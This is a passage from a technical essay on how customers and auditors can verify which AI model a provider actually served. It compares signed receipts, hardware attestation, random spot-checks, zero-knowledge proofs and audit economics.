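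Outsiders could watch official providers more closely than they do. Some APIs return log probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposes requesting a single token repeatedly and testing whether its average log probability has changed. The method detects a change as small as one step of further training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. It compares the provider with its own past, so it needs no trusted copy of the model. But the test shows only that something changed, and a provider that had used the cheap model from the first day would pass.

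### Reasons to trust the provider anyway

A large provider has a reputation to lose. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Willison welcomed Anthropic's detailed explanation of its 2025 bugs but wrote that its reputation for serving its models reliably had "taken a notable hit". Anthropic had made honest mistakes and published them, so a company caught cheating could expect much worse. But a provider's reputation suffers only from what people find out, and Anthropic's bugs took weeks to identify even though they were conspicuous. A provider that sent 5% of its easier questions to a slightly weaker model would run much less risk of being caught, and would avoid the embarrassment that Anthropic accepted by publishing.

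Contracts can give large customers some protection. A bank could require a fixed model version, notice of any change and the right to inspect the provider's serving logs. These terms work well against open changes, such as the early retirement of a version. They work less well against a hidden swap, because the bank needs a reason to inspect the logs and the provider keeps them. Individual subscribers can rarely negotiate such terms.

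Liability runs into a problem of proof. In the code-review example, suppose the customer installs the software, a weakness that the review missed comes to light, and the customer blames a substituted model. F itself misses 20% of weaknesses, so the miss alone is weak evidence. With the same numbers, the chance that the provider used the substitute rises from 5% to

(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 16%.

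A court that wanted the claim to be more likely true than not would need a good deal more than that.

Many users already trust the provider with something more valuable than the right choice of model. A firm that uploads its contracts relies on the provider not to leak them, so it may seem odd to worry about which model reads them. I don't think this is a bad argument for the firm itself.

 

The two kinds of trust differ, though, because a provider has more incentive to substitute a cheaper model than to leak a contract. Substitution saves it money on every request and the victim probably won't notice, while a leak gains it little and may well be discovered. The argument also applies only to people who chose the provider. The supplier's customer never uploaded anything, and a regulator has to check the company whether or not its users trust it.

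Signed replies are supposed to make up for some of this, because a provider can't later deny a reply that carries its signature. If an employee or a court eventually reveals that the provider was running a cheaper model that month, every receipt naming the expensive one becomes evidence of a false statement. That would increase the penalty, but the penalty is only half of what deters a cheat. If a swap saves the provider s, the chance of exposure is p and the loss on exposure is L, then cheating pays whenever

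s > p × L.

Suppose swapping in a cheaper model would save the provider $10 million a year, and the chance that anyone proves it is 1%. Exposure would have to cost the provider more than $1 billion to make honesty the better choice. If the chance of proof were 10%, that threshold would fall to $100 million. Signed receipts can increase the loss from exposure, but they barely change the chance of proof, because a signature on a reply doesn't help anyone test which model wrote it.

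A dishonest provider could be exposed even without cryptography. A large, permanent model swap would need engineers to set it up and would leave traces in logs and hardware bills, and people change jobs and talk. Trusting the provider is therefore safer against company-wide fraud than against small or occasional fraud. A signed receipt would deter both better if it contained a weight commitment instead of a model name, and if the provider had to prove that those weights produced any reply a customer later challenged, because others could then test the signed claim.

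## Attested hardware and reliance on the chip maker

A provider signs its own receipts, whereas a hardware attestation is signed by a chip and states which software the chip is running. The chip signs with a built-in key that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to use for anything else. If the software runs only the committed weights W, the attestation supports S2 with a tiny fraction of the computation a proof requires.

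### From a measurement to a TLS session

Recent server processors can run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the physical machine's owner never receives. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is called SEV-SNP. Nvidia's H100 and B200 GPUs have a confidential mode that extends this protection to the GPU.

The processor computes a hash, called the measurement, of the software loaded into the virtual machine at startup. It then signs a statement, called a quote, that contains the measurement and a short field that the program fills in. The chip maker certifies the signing key, so anyone can check the signature. *PAL\*M* (2026) explains that the GPU signs a separate report about its own firmware and settings, which the virtual machine has to check before relying on the GPU. According to Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security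 with confidential computing*, the processor encrypts prompts and weights before they go to the GPU, which decrypts them only after verifying the environment.

A quote shows that the program is running somewhere, but a client also needs to confirm that it is connected to that program. The program therefore generates a key pair inside the encrypted memory and puts the public key in the quote, as *Verifying TEE Applications* describes for one open-source framework. During the TLS handshake, the server proves that it holds the private key for the public key it presents. If that public key is the same as the one in the quote, the client is connected to the measured program.

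The quote also has to be recent. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an attested service from Meta whose quotes originally contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client. An attacker who stole a protected machine's keys once could have kept presenting its old quote from a fake server. Meta now includes in the quote a random number that the client sends in the TLS handshake.

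This is easy to confuse with TLS attestation by a notary, because both produce a signature connected with a TLS session.

| | TLS attestation by a notary | Hardware attestation bound to TLS |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | An independent notary | A chip in the server |
| What the signature identifies | The server's web address and the bytes it sent | The program at the other end |
| What the provider has to do | Nothing | Run the program on suitable hardware and let others inspect it |
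| Statement supported | S1 | S2, under further conditions |

Binding a quote to a session still convinces only the client, because the client shares the session keys. For a software supplier to show its customer an attested code review, the program would also have to sign the request and the reply with its private key. That is a signed receipt from a known program instead of a company. (The attested gateways described earlier sign such records, but the program they measure is a relay, and the model runs elsewhere.)

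### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement of the program doesn't normally cover the model. Tinfoil, a company that runs open models in attested hardware, explains in *Attestation architecture* that the program loads the weights from disk after startup, when the processor has already taken its measurement. A provider could therefore replace the weight files without changing the quote.

Tinfoil ties the model's weights to the attestation with a weight commitment, a single root hash of the read-only volume that holds them. It puts the root hash in a configuration file and a hash of that file in the software that the processor measures, so the attestation quote depends on every weight. As the model loads, the software checks each disk read against the root hash and rejects data that doesn't match.

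Someone also has to read the program's source code, because a program with a genuine measurement could load the right weights and still send easy questions to another server or add an instruction to every prompt. The inspector then has to compile the source code and get the same measurement as the server's. Otherwise, there is no evidence that the server runs the code the inspector read.

Even a careful inspection can miss inputs that the measurement doesn't cover. Trail of Bits found 28 problems in Meta's service before its launch, eight of them severe. In one, the program read settings after it was measured, so a malicious employee could have used them to load additional code without invalidating the quote. Meta fixed 16 problems completely and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. A smaller provider might not pay for such an audit, and every new version of the program needs at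 least some inspection.

If these conditions hold, hardware attestation covers several things that current proofs don't. The provider can serve its ordinary floating-point model with long prompts, and the inspected program can fix the system prompt and the reasoning budget. The weights can stay secret. Tinfoil (2026) describes an arrangement in which an auditor supplies test questions and code, a lab supplies its weights, and the auditor receives only the results. If the lab's public service later attested to the same root hash, the auditor would know that the public gets the tested model.

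### Overheads on recent GPUs

In confidential mode, the chips do the model's arithmetic at almost full speed, and most of the slowdown comes from communication. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found this by running the same work on the same B200 machine with the protection on and off. The CPU sends the GPU its instructions over an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds to each. One nine-billion-parameter model needed about 185 instructions per generation step, so this added about 2.2 milliseconds, nearly the whole increase from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds per step. Sending the instructions in bundles removes most of this delay. If a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them adds more delay, mainly while they process the prompt.

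Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, measured larger losses on an older GPU. They report throughput gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% relative to the slower throughput in confidential mode, whereas the table gives the loss relative to normal operation.

| Model | GPUs | Conditions | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 B200 | Standard software | 34–39% |
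| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 B200 | Modified software, 1,024-token prompts, 256-token replies | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, 229 billion parameters | 4 B200s | Modified software, 2,048-token replies | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s | Modified software, 2,048-token replies | About 3% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 B200s | Modified software, 256-token replies | 14.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 B200s | Modified software, 4,000-token prompts | 11.1% |
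| Qwen3.5-397B | 8 B200s | Modified software, 32,000-token prompts | 1.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 H100 | 10 requests a second | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 H100 | 5 requests a second | 17.5% |

In Wang and colleagues' test, users also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first token. In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek and Copik got a better result on the same type of GPU, a loss of 4% to 8% that shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same trend on the newer H200. The differences are probably due more to software and load than to the chips. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and their best figures depend on changes that the standard serving programs did not yet include, so a provider will probably need to do some engineering before it sees a 3% loss.

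If protection reduces throughput by 3%, a service that keeps 100 GPUs busy would need about three more. At 17.5% it would need 21 more, still far fewer than the thousands that proofs would require. Protection slows training somewhat more. Training on eight B200s took 11% to 24% longer, which is above the single-digit limit in the proposal for verifying international agreements.

### Anthropic's published design

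Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) outlines how a frontier developer might use such hardware. The design, which Anthropic describes as a sketch of early research, is meant to keep users' data and the model's weights secret, even from attackers who have broken into most of Anthropic's systems. Anthropic published the paper with a longer report, *Confidential Inference Systems*, written with the security company Pattern Labs.

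An API server decrypts the incoming request, turns it into tokens, encrypts it again and passes it to the inference server. On that server, only a small program called the loader, which runs in its own virtual machine, can decrypt the request, send it to the accelerator (the GPU or similar chip that runs the model) and encrypt the reply. The model's weights stay encrypted in storage, and the loader decrypts them and never releases them.

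Each time the loader starts, a separate security chip, called a trusted platform module (TPM), hashes every stage of the startup. A keyserver compares the final hash with the expected value, and only if the two match does it release the loader's decryption keys. The loader accepts only programs signed by Anthropic's build system, which requires several engineers to review the code. Engineers can therefore change the rest of the inference server as often as they like without putting the secrets at risk.

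This would do little for a customer who suspects Anthropic of swapping models, because Anthropic reviews the code, signs it, and runs the keyserver that accepts or rejects the code's measurement. Anthropic also says the loader does not depend on the model's architecture, so it would presumably run a smaller model too if the program had the right signature. To reassure that customer, the design would need a published weight commitment and an outsider who checks the measurements. Anthropic says it is exploring a version in which other parties validate the code and run their own keyservers, which would provide the outside check.

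Google's Private AI Compute has the same limitation, because Google chooses the values that a server's attestation must match. According to Google's November 2025 technical brief, as quoted by noze, a server gets its credentials only after its attestation matches these "internal reference values".

### An audit of Venice

Venice sells access to many models and offers some with encryption and hardware attestation. *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* describes an audit of the service that Juraj Bednar published in August 2026. Bednar wrote a program that connects to Venice, and he seems to have used AI models for part of the audit.

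The customer's computer checks an Intel quote and encrypts the prompt to the key inside it, so Venice itself handles only encrypted text. A gateway in attested hardware, run by the company Phala, decrypts the prompt. The gateway requests a quote from the next machine, a router, and ties the TLS connection to the key in that quote. The customer has verified the gateway's code and so knows that it performs this check. Bednar downloaded the router's quote and confirmed that it was valid.

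He also found several weaknesses. The gateway ran a development version of its operating system and compiled its own code at startup using stored files that nobody had measured. The attestation didn't show whether the gateway's operator could log in with full control. If the router failed its check, the gateway recorded the failure and sent the prompt anyway. The router then forwarded the prompt to a GPU machine whose serving software and weights weren't measured at all.

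The last finding matters most for S2, because the attestation covered the route to the model but not the model itself. Juraj (2026) leaves whether the weights are genuine off the list of problems in his summary, because a swapped model gives worse answers but doesn't leak the prompt. That is fair for a customer who wants privacy, but the attestation provides almost no evidence of which model answered, however well the gateway works.

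Model swaps do happen on attested services. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public dashboard that tests them daily, reports that on 5 May 2026 a client program detected NEAR AI answering requests for DeepSeek-V3.1 with Qwen3.5-122B. The program compared the model's name with the one requested, and presumably detected the swap because the service reported the real name, as OpenAI's server had in the Codex case.

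### Attacks that the guarantees exclude

Researchers have broken the protections of both Intel's and AMD's processors. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential GPUs, cites attacks on AMD's SEV-SNP from 2024 and 2025 and another on Intel's TDX. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) cites further 2025 work against TDX. Some of these attacks use side channels, inferring secrets from indirect signs such as timing. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with an update.

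Physical attacks are harder to fix. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes one, disclosed in October 2025, that affects current Intel and AMD servers. The researchers report extracting attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and passing Nvidia's GPU attestation while running a workload without any protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges this research and two earlier physical attacks, and states that Intel's guarantee still does not cover such attacks. According to SC Media, neither Intel nor AMD plans to issue a fix. According to noze, Nvidia's description of the H100's confidential mode also excludes sophisticated physical attacks.

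The chip makers expect whoever operates the machine to guard it. That works for a hospital that rents a server in a well-run data centre and worries about hackers or other tenants, but it works badly when the customer suspects the provider, because the guarantee then relies on the provider to protect the hardware from attack. The provider has unlimited time alone with its servers. If it extracted one key, it could run a model that is cheaper to run on any computer and sign statements that the approved program was running with W, and those statements would pass all the customer's checks.

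Renting the machines from an independent cloud company reduces this risk, because the provider would need help from someone in the data centre. *Proof of Cloud* proposes evidence of which data centre a virtual machine is running in, and Chuang and colleagues report that several services have begun to check locations or to accept only listed chips. These measures are useful against a small reseller that keeps servers on its own premises, but a company that runs its own data centres would pass a location check honestly and could still tamper with its machines.

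### The trust that remains

A verifier who has checked the whole chain may conclude:

*If the chip maker certifies only genuine chips, nobody has extracted a key or broken the chip's isolation, and the inspected program does what its inspectors believe, then W produced y from x.*

With attested hardware, the customer no longer has to assume that the provider runs the model it names, but does have to trust the makers of the processor and the GPU, the people who inspected the program, and anyone with physical access to the machine. A proof of inference doesn't require trust in the hardware.

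Bednar argues that it is reasonable to trust the chip makers. Intel could give a provider the means to sign false statements, but discovery would ruin its reputation, and it has little reason to take that risk for a company as small as Venice. The argument is weaker for the largest AI companies, whose orders matter much more to chip makers. It fails if the provider designs its own chips. Google runs the models in Private AI Compute on its own processors, so a customer who distrusts Google gains little from those chips' signatures.

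Attestation is useful to a customer who distrusts a reseller that rents its machines from a reputable cloud company. It gives much less assurance to a regulator examining a developer that owns its data centres, but it still helps. Without it, a provider can swap models by changing one line in a configuration file, perhaps by accident. If the weights are attested, the checks would catch an accidental swap. To swap models deliberately, the provider would have to break into its own hardware, and it would be hard to pass that off as a routing mistake.

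## Checking a random part of the work

Attested hardware is cheap to use because the customer trusts the chip maker. A verifier who doesn't want to rely on the provider or its hardware can instead save money by checking a random part of the computation and accepting a small risk of failing to detect cheating.

### How many checks a verifier needs

Suppose a fraction s of the work is bad and the verifier checks k pieces chosen at random. Each check misses the bad part with probability 1 − s, so the chance that at least one check finds it is

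1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

| Checks (k) | s = 0.5 | s = 0.1 | s = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 65% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 99.9999% | 88% | 2.0% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 99.997% | 9.5% |

The chance of missing bad work depends on the fraction of the work that is bad and the number of random checks. If half is bad, 20 checks miss the problem about once in a million times, whether the model did a thousand operations or a trillion. If a tenth is bad, reaching the same confidence takes 132 checks. If only one piece in a thousand is bad, the verifier needs about 4,600 checks to have a 99% chance of finding a bad piece.

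The formula holds only if the provider commits to its work before it learns which pieces the verifier will check, and gets only one selection. Some schemes derive the selection from a hash of the provider's commitment, so that the verifier doesn't have to take part. A provider can then change an irrelevant random number in the commitment to get a new selection, and repeat this in private until a selection misses the bad part. With Q attempts, its chance of success is up to Q × (1 − s)ᵏ, so these schemes need many more checks.

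### Following one path through a trace

Anchuri and colleagues use random checks to verify a single reply. The provider runs the model, commits to the trace by hashing its values together, and sends this commitment with the reply. The verifier then picks a random value in the model's last layer. The provider reveals that value, the values in the previous layer that feed into it, and the weights that connect them, along with evidence that they match the trace commitment and the published weight commitment. The verifier repeats this one step of the computation:

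a_j = φ(Σ w_ij × a_i),

where a_j is the chosen value, the a_i are the values that feed into it, the w_ij are the weights, and φ is a fixed function. The verifier then picks one of the a_i at random, checks it in the same way, and continues until it reaches the request.

A path through the trace always includes the late layers, where related models differ more than in the early ones. It also ends at the request, which the provider can't alter. Checking isolated values from anywhere in the trace would be simpler, but many of these checks would pass for the wrong model because related models compute nearly the same values in their early layers.

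For Llama-2-7B, zkLLM takes 388 seconds to make a proof. With random checking, committing to the trace takes 5.8 milliseconds, plus 0.007 milliseconds for each value opened. Verification takes 12 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The proof is larger, at 3.4 megabytes instead of 183 kilobytes, partly because it has to include the weights for each step checked.

The provider saves this time by giving up full soundness. The scheme's main security claim covers only a provider that runs a different model, gets substantially different output and commits to that model's real trace. The evidence for this claim is experimental. Anchuri and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, whose weights differ by about 5%, on 25 pieces of text. The average discrepancy rose from about 0.01 in the first of the model's 32 blocks to 0.27 in the last, enough to tell the two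 apart. The team also tried to forge traces that would pass by adjusting the values with the method used to train models. Across about 3.5 million paths, the smallest discrepancy was 0.37. These results are encouraging but cover only the attacks the team tried.

A provider that changes very little can escape detection. If it alters one value in a layer of N values, a random path detects the change with probability at most 1/N. Many layers of Llama-2-7B are 4,096 values wide, so a 99% chance of detection would take about 19,000 paths. At 3.4 megabytes each, the proofs would fill about 64 gigabytes, less any data the paths share. This cheat doesn't save the provider money, because it must still run nearly the whole model correctly. It would be more useful to an intruder who wants to change a particular answer. A lightly quantized copy of the right model might also escape detection, since the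 claim covers only models with substantially different output.

Merbaum and colleagues use an error-correcting code that catches single wrong values in matrix products. Their method requires the customer's computer to follow the entire run, whereas Anchuri's verifier checks only one path.

Anchuri's scheme isn't zero-knowledge, because every path reveals some weights and intermediate values. It also needs a verifier who sends the random choices after receiving the commitment, and designing a secure version without this exchange is an open problem. The scheme therefore suits a customer or auditor of an open model better than a software supplier who wants to show evidence to a client months later.

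### Sampling the computation that was served

FlashProve-Next, the system in Song's single-author preprint of November 2026, makes random checks of the floating-point computation that the provider actually served, without revealing the weights.

While the model answers, extra code records the inputs and outputs of every large step. Afterwards, a separate program commits to this record and selects pieces at random, favoring those that take more computation. It then proves in zero knowledge that each selected piece is correct to within a limit for rounding error. Each check starts from the recorded inputs to that piece, so rounding errors from earlier steps don't accumulate.

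The program runs separate sets of checks on the computation for the input, the computation for the generated tokens, and the choice of each token. If it ran only one set, a provider given a 10,000-token prompt could generate all 500 tokens of the reply with a model that needs less compute, and only about 5% of the total work would be incorrect.

Song's guarantee applies when the share of bad items in any of the three sets reaches a public threshold, and the number of checks depends on that threshold. With the figures below, a dishonest provider that makes 2⁶⁴ attempts has a chance of success below 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

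| Threshold for bad work | Checks in each set | Total checks | Proving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (default) | 105 | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 205 | 615 | 1.95 times as much |
| 20% | 327 | 981 | 3.1 times as much |
| 10% | 691 | 2,073 | 6.6 times as much |

Song admits that, with the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the work or replace just under half of the generated tokens in every reply without violating the guarantee. The detection formula suggests that going quite that far would be hard, because 105 random checks would almost always hit such a large bad part. But if 10% of the work is bad, about one selection in 64,000 misses it, and a computer can try that many very quickly. With all 2⁶⁴ attempts, a provider could avoid detection with about a third of the work bad.

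A verifier who takes part can prevent these repeated attempts. In FlashProve-Next's other mode, the provider sends a hash of its record as soon as the reply ends, and the verifier saves the hash before releasing a random number that determines the selection. Song uses 51 checks in each set, or 153 in total. If the provider gets only one selection and 10% of the work is bad, it passes 51 checks about 1 time in 200. This mode gives better protection against moderate cheating with half as many checks, but an outsider who reads the proof later has to trust that the verifier chose the number fairly.

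Song chose the 50% threshold because most ways of saving money affect far more than half of the work. In tests on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, switching to another model made at least 82% of the work bad, and storing the weights in four or eight bits made 68% bad. One trick initially got through. A provider could skip every second layer and record zeros as the inputs to the skipped steps. Any weights multiplied by zero give zero, so these steps would pass. This saved 38% of the computation, but only 0.01% of the work counted as bad. Song now also counts a piece as bad if certain earlier steps that it depends on are bad, which raises the figure to 98.7%. (Elsewhere the preprint gives 38% for the same trick, which would be below the default threshold.)

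Two gaps remain. A provider could replace the model's internal record of the prompt with zeros from an early layer onward. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work on the prompt while only about 4% counted as bad, but hasn't measured how much it would harm the reply. The second gap affects long texts, where attention gives most earlier tokens very little weight. A provider could ignore many of these tokens without exceeding the limits for rounding. At 32,768 tokens, this could save up to 55% of the computation, or up to 37% if the provider also has to record one extra value per attention head. Both figures assume the provider knows in advance which tokens it can ignore.

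So far Song has made complete proofs only for small models.

| Model | Checks | GPU | Proving time | Proof size | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 315 | RTX 4070 Ti Super | 3,878 s | 150 MB | 12.0 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 153 | RTX 6000D | 570 s | 8.4 MB | 10.8 s |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | RTX 6000D | 273 s | 8.4 MB | 7.2 s |

The 153-check proof took about 103 times as long as the model took to write the reply. The baseline was a GPU handling one request at a time. The busy servers in FlashProve's comparison are much faster per token, so the overhead would be higher against them. Random checks have therefore not yet brought the overhead of zero-knowledge proofs below that of FlashProve's full proofs. They may do so for large models, because the number of checks doesn't grow with the model, but this needs to be tested.

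In wider tests on five models with up to 30 billion parameters, the rounding limits rejected none of about 1.85 million honestly computed blocks. But the limits depend on the server's settings. With a default setting of PyTorch, a widely used program for running models, 2,268 of 3,024 results from two kinds of matrix multiplication in Qwen3-0.6B fell outside the limits. Changing that setting and computing the final token scores at higher precision reduced throughput by 1.2% to 2.7%. Recording the computation on Qwen3-4B reduced it by another 1% to 13%.

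### Running the model again

A verifier that has the weights doesn't need a cryptographic proof, because it can run the model again and compare the results. This takes less GPU time than generating the original reply, because the verifier already has all the tokens and can process them together, like a prompt.

TOPLOC, the fingerprinting method mentioned earlier, reduces the data needed for the comparison. The provider saves the largest values from the model's final layer, encoded in 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 8 kilobytes for a 1,000-token reply. The verifier runs the model over the request and reply and checks whether its own values are close enough to the saved ones, allowing for differences between GPUs.

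A fingerprint like this shows that the named model processed the reply, but perhaps not that it chose the words. A provider could write the reply with a cheap model, then run the named model over the text once to get the right fingerprint. To catch this, the verifier also has to check the choice of tokens. DiFR, another method Song describes, can do this by having the provider and verifier use the same random seed. It distinguishes four-bit copies of a model from the original almost perfectly. SVIP trains a small extra model to recognize the named model's internal values. Song puts its rates of missed swaps and false alarms both below 5%, but Anchuri and colleagues point out that it needs a trusted intermediary to distribute secrets to users.

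If the verifier can't run the whole model, it can ask two providers and compare their answers. When they disagree, a method from Anchuri and colleagues repeatedly narrows down where their traces first differ, and the verifier then checks one small step to find which provider is wrong. The number of rounds grows logarithmically with the model's size. If each round halves the range, searching seven billion values takes 33 rounds. This works only if at least one provider is honest and both are supposed to compute exactly the same thing.

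For an open model, rerunning the model is probably the best way to audit replies. An auditor with suitable GPUs could recheck 1% of replies using less than 1% of the GPU time the service uses. For a closed model, the auditor also needs the secret weights, the full text of any hidden prompt and sometimes the random seed. A developer might give these to a government institute or a trusted evaluator, but not to ordinary customers, who would have to trust that auditor.

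### Hidden test tokens

In February 2026, Pal and colleagues proposed a method for customers who already use private inference, where the provider runs the model on encrypted text that it can't read. The customer inserts three extra tokens at random positions in the prompt and sets the attention rules so that these tokens don't affect the real text. A trusted party has already published the scores that the correct model gives for many sets of three tokens. If the provider's scores for the extra tokens match the published ones, the customer concludes that the provider ran the right model.

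The provider can't tell which tokens are tests. A 100-token prompt allows 176,851 sets of test positions. The scores are also specific to the model. Rounding differences between honest runs changed them by at most 11 on the team's scale, while one further training step changed them by at least 471.

However, the provider could skip one token at random. With 100 real tokens and three tests, it would avoid the tests 97% of the time. A second version of the method therefore adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to every real token, and a small program identifies the pattern from the model's output for about 99% of tokens. If the errors were independent, an honest provider would pass every check in a 128-token run only 28% of the time. The customer could tolerate a few errors, but the provider could then skip a few tokens.

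On Llama-2-7B, this version took 22 seconds to generate one token, compared with 370 seconds for zkLLM. Nearly all of that time goes to encryption, so the method makes sense mainly for customers who want private inference anyway. It requires the model's weights to be public, and the fast version splits the computation between two parties who must not collude.

### Random audits of signed replies

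Full proofs can also be part of a random check if the provider proves only some of its replies. A service could do this as follows:

1. The provider signs a receipt for every reply, containing the weight commitment and hashes of the request and reply.
2. At the end of each day, it publishes one hash that fixes the complete list of receipts.
3. A random number that the provider can't predict or influence selects some of the receipts.
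4. The provider has to prove the selected replies by a deadline. A missing proof counts as a failure.

If proving a reply takes 72 times the GPU time of processing it, a service that keeps 100 GPUs busy would need 72 more to audit 1% of its replies, or about seven more to audit 0.1%. At FlashProve's higher overhead of 94 times, it would need 94 more to audit 1%, or about nine more to audit 0.1%.

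The chance of catching a provider depends on the number of audited replies. The table shows this chance for a service that sends a million replies a day, assuming that a proof always exposes a swapped model.

| Share of replies swapped | 100 audits (0.7% more GPU time) | 1,000 audits (7% more) | 10,000 audits (72% more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.996% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
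| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |

A larger service can audit a smaller share of its replies. With a billion replies a day, 1,000 audits would give the same protection for less than 0.01% more GPU time.

FlashProve would catch somewhat less than the table suggests, because by default each proof strictly checks only one token. The auditor could choose a random position in each selected reply. If the cheaper model picks a different token from the committed model at 30% of positions, 1,000 audits would have a 95% chance of catching a provider that swaps 1% of its replies, instead of a 99.996% chance. The service would also have to use the model's top-ranked token every time, and long conversations could not be audited until a prover can handle them.

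The provider has to serve the same model that it proves. If it serves the ordinary floating-point model but proves the integer one, honest replies will fail the audit, so nobody can fairly punish a failure. Serving the integer model solves this, but it takes more GPU time for every reply, about 70% more in Solberg's test, and that could easily cost more than the audits.

An integer model makes it easier to prove a reply later, because the provider can rerun it exactly and needs to keep only the text, the settings and any random seed. A floating-point run may come out differently the second time, so FlashProve-Next needs the original trace. For Qwen3-0.6B, Song recorded 0.82 megabytes per token, or 820 megabytes for 1,000 tokens, and a larger model would produce more. A provider using this method would want to learn soon after each reply whether it had been selected for proof, so that it could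 delete the traces of the others. Song also relies on audits to limit costs, and suggests proving at most 1% of replies.

The provider must not be able to predict which replies the auditor will check. If it can, it can run the right model for those and a cheaper one for everything else. It could do the same if the auditor checked only replies to its own questions and the provider recognized them, so the auditor should select from all customers' traffic. The random number used to select replies could come from a public source or from several parties who don't trust one another.

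The provider might also leave swapped replies off the list. Customers can prevent this by checking that their receipts are on it, which their software could do automatically. With a million receipts, proving that one is on the list takes only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. The customer who received a selected reply could also check its proof, so that no outside auditor has to read the conversation.

Finally, failure has to cost the provider more than it gains by cheating. Suppose it would save G dollars a year by swapping every reply, and pays a penalty of L dollars if an audit exposes it. If it swaps a fraction f of its replies and faces n random audits a year, it saves f × G and expects to lose

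[1 − (1 − f)ⁿ] × L.

With even one audit, the expected loss is at least f × L, so a penalty larger than G makes any amount of swapping unprofitable on average. In the earlier example, a provider saved $10 million a year and had a 1% chance of exposure, so the loss on exposure had to exceed $1 billion. With random audits, a penalty of just over $10 million would be enough. More audits are still useful, because a provider might risk a single one.

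Someone must be able to collect the penalty. A large customer could write it into a contract, a regulator could impose a fine, or the provider could leave a deposit with a third party. Anchuri and colleagues also mention having the user pay only if the reply passes the check. Penalties are much less useful against the unofficial resellers described earlier, unless the resellers pay a deposit first, because most are run by people without a verifiable identity.

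Random audits protect a service's customers as a group better than they protect any one customer. If the provider swaps the model only for a firm that sends 100 requests, auditing 0.1% of replies has about a 10% chance of catching the swap. It has a 0.1% chance of catching an intruder who alters a single reply. A firm that depends on one answer, such as a review of its payment software, would need the right to demand a proof of that reply.
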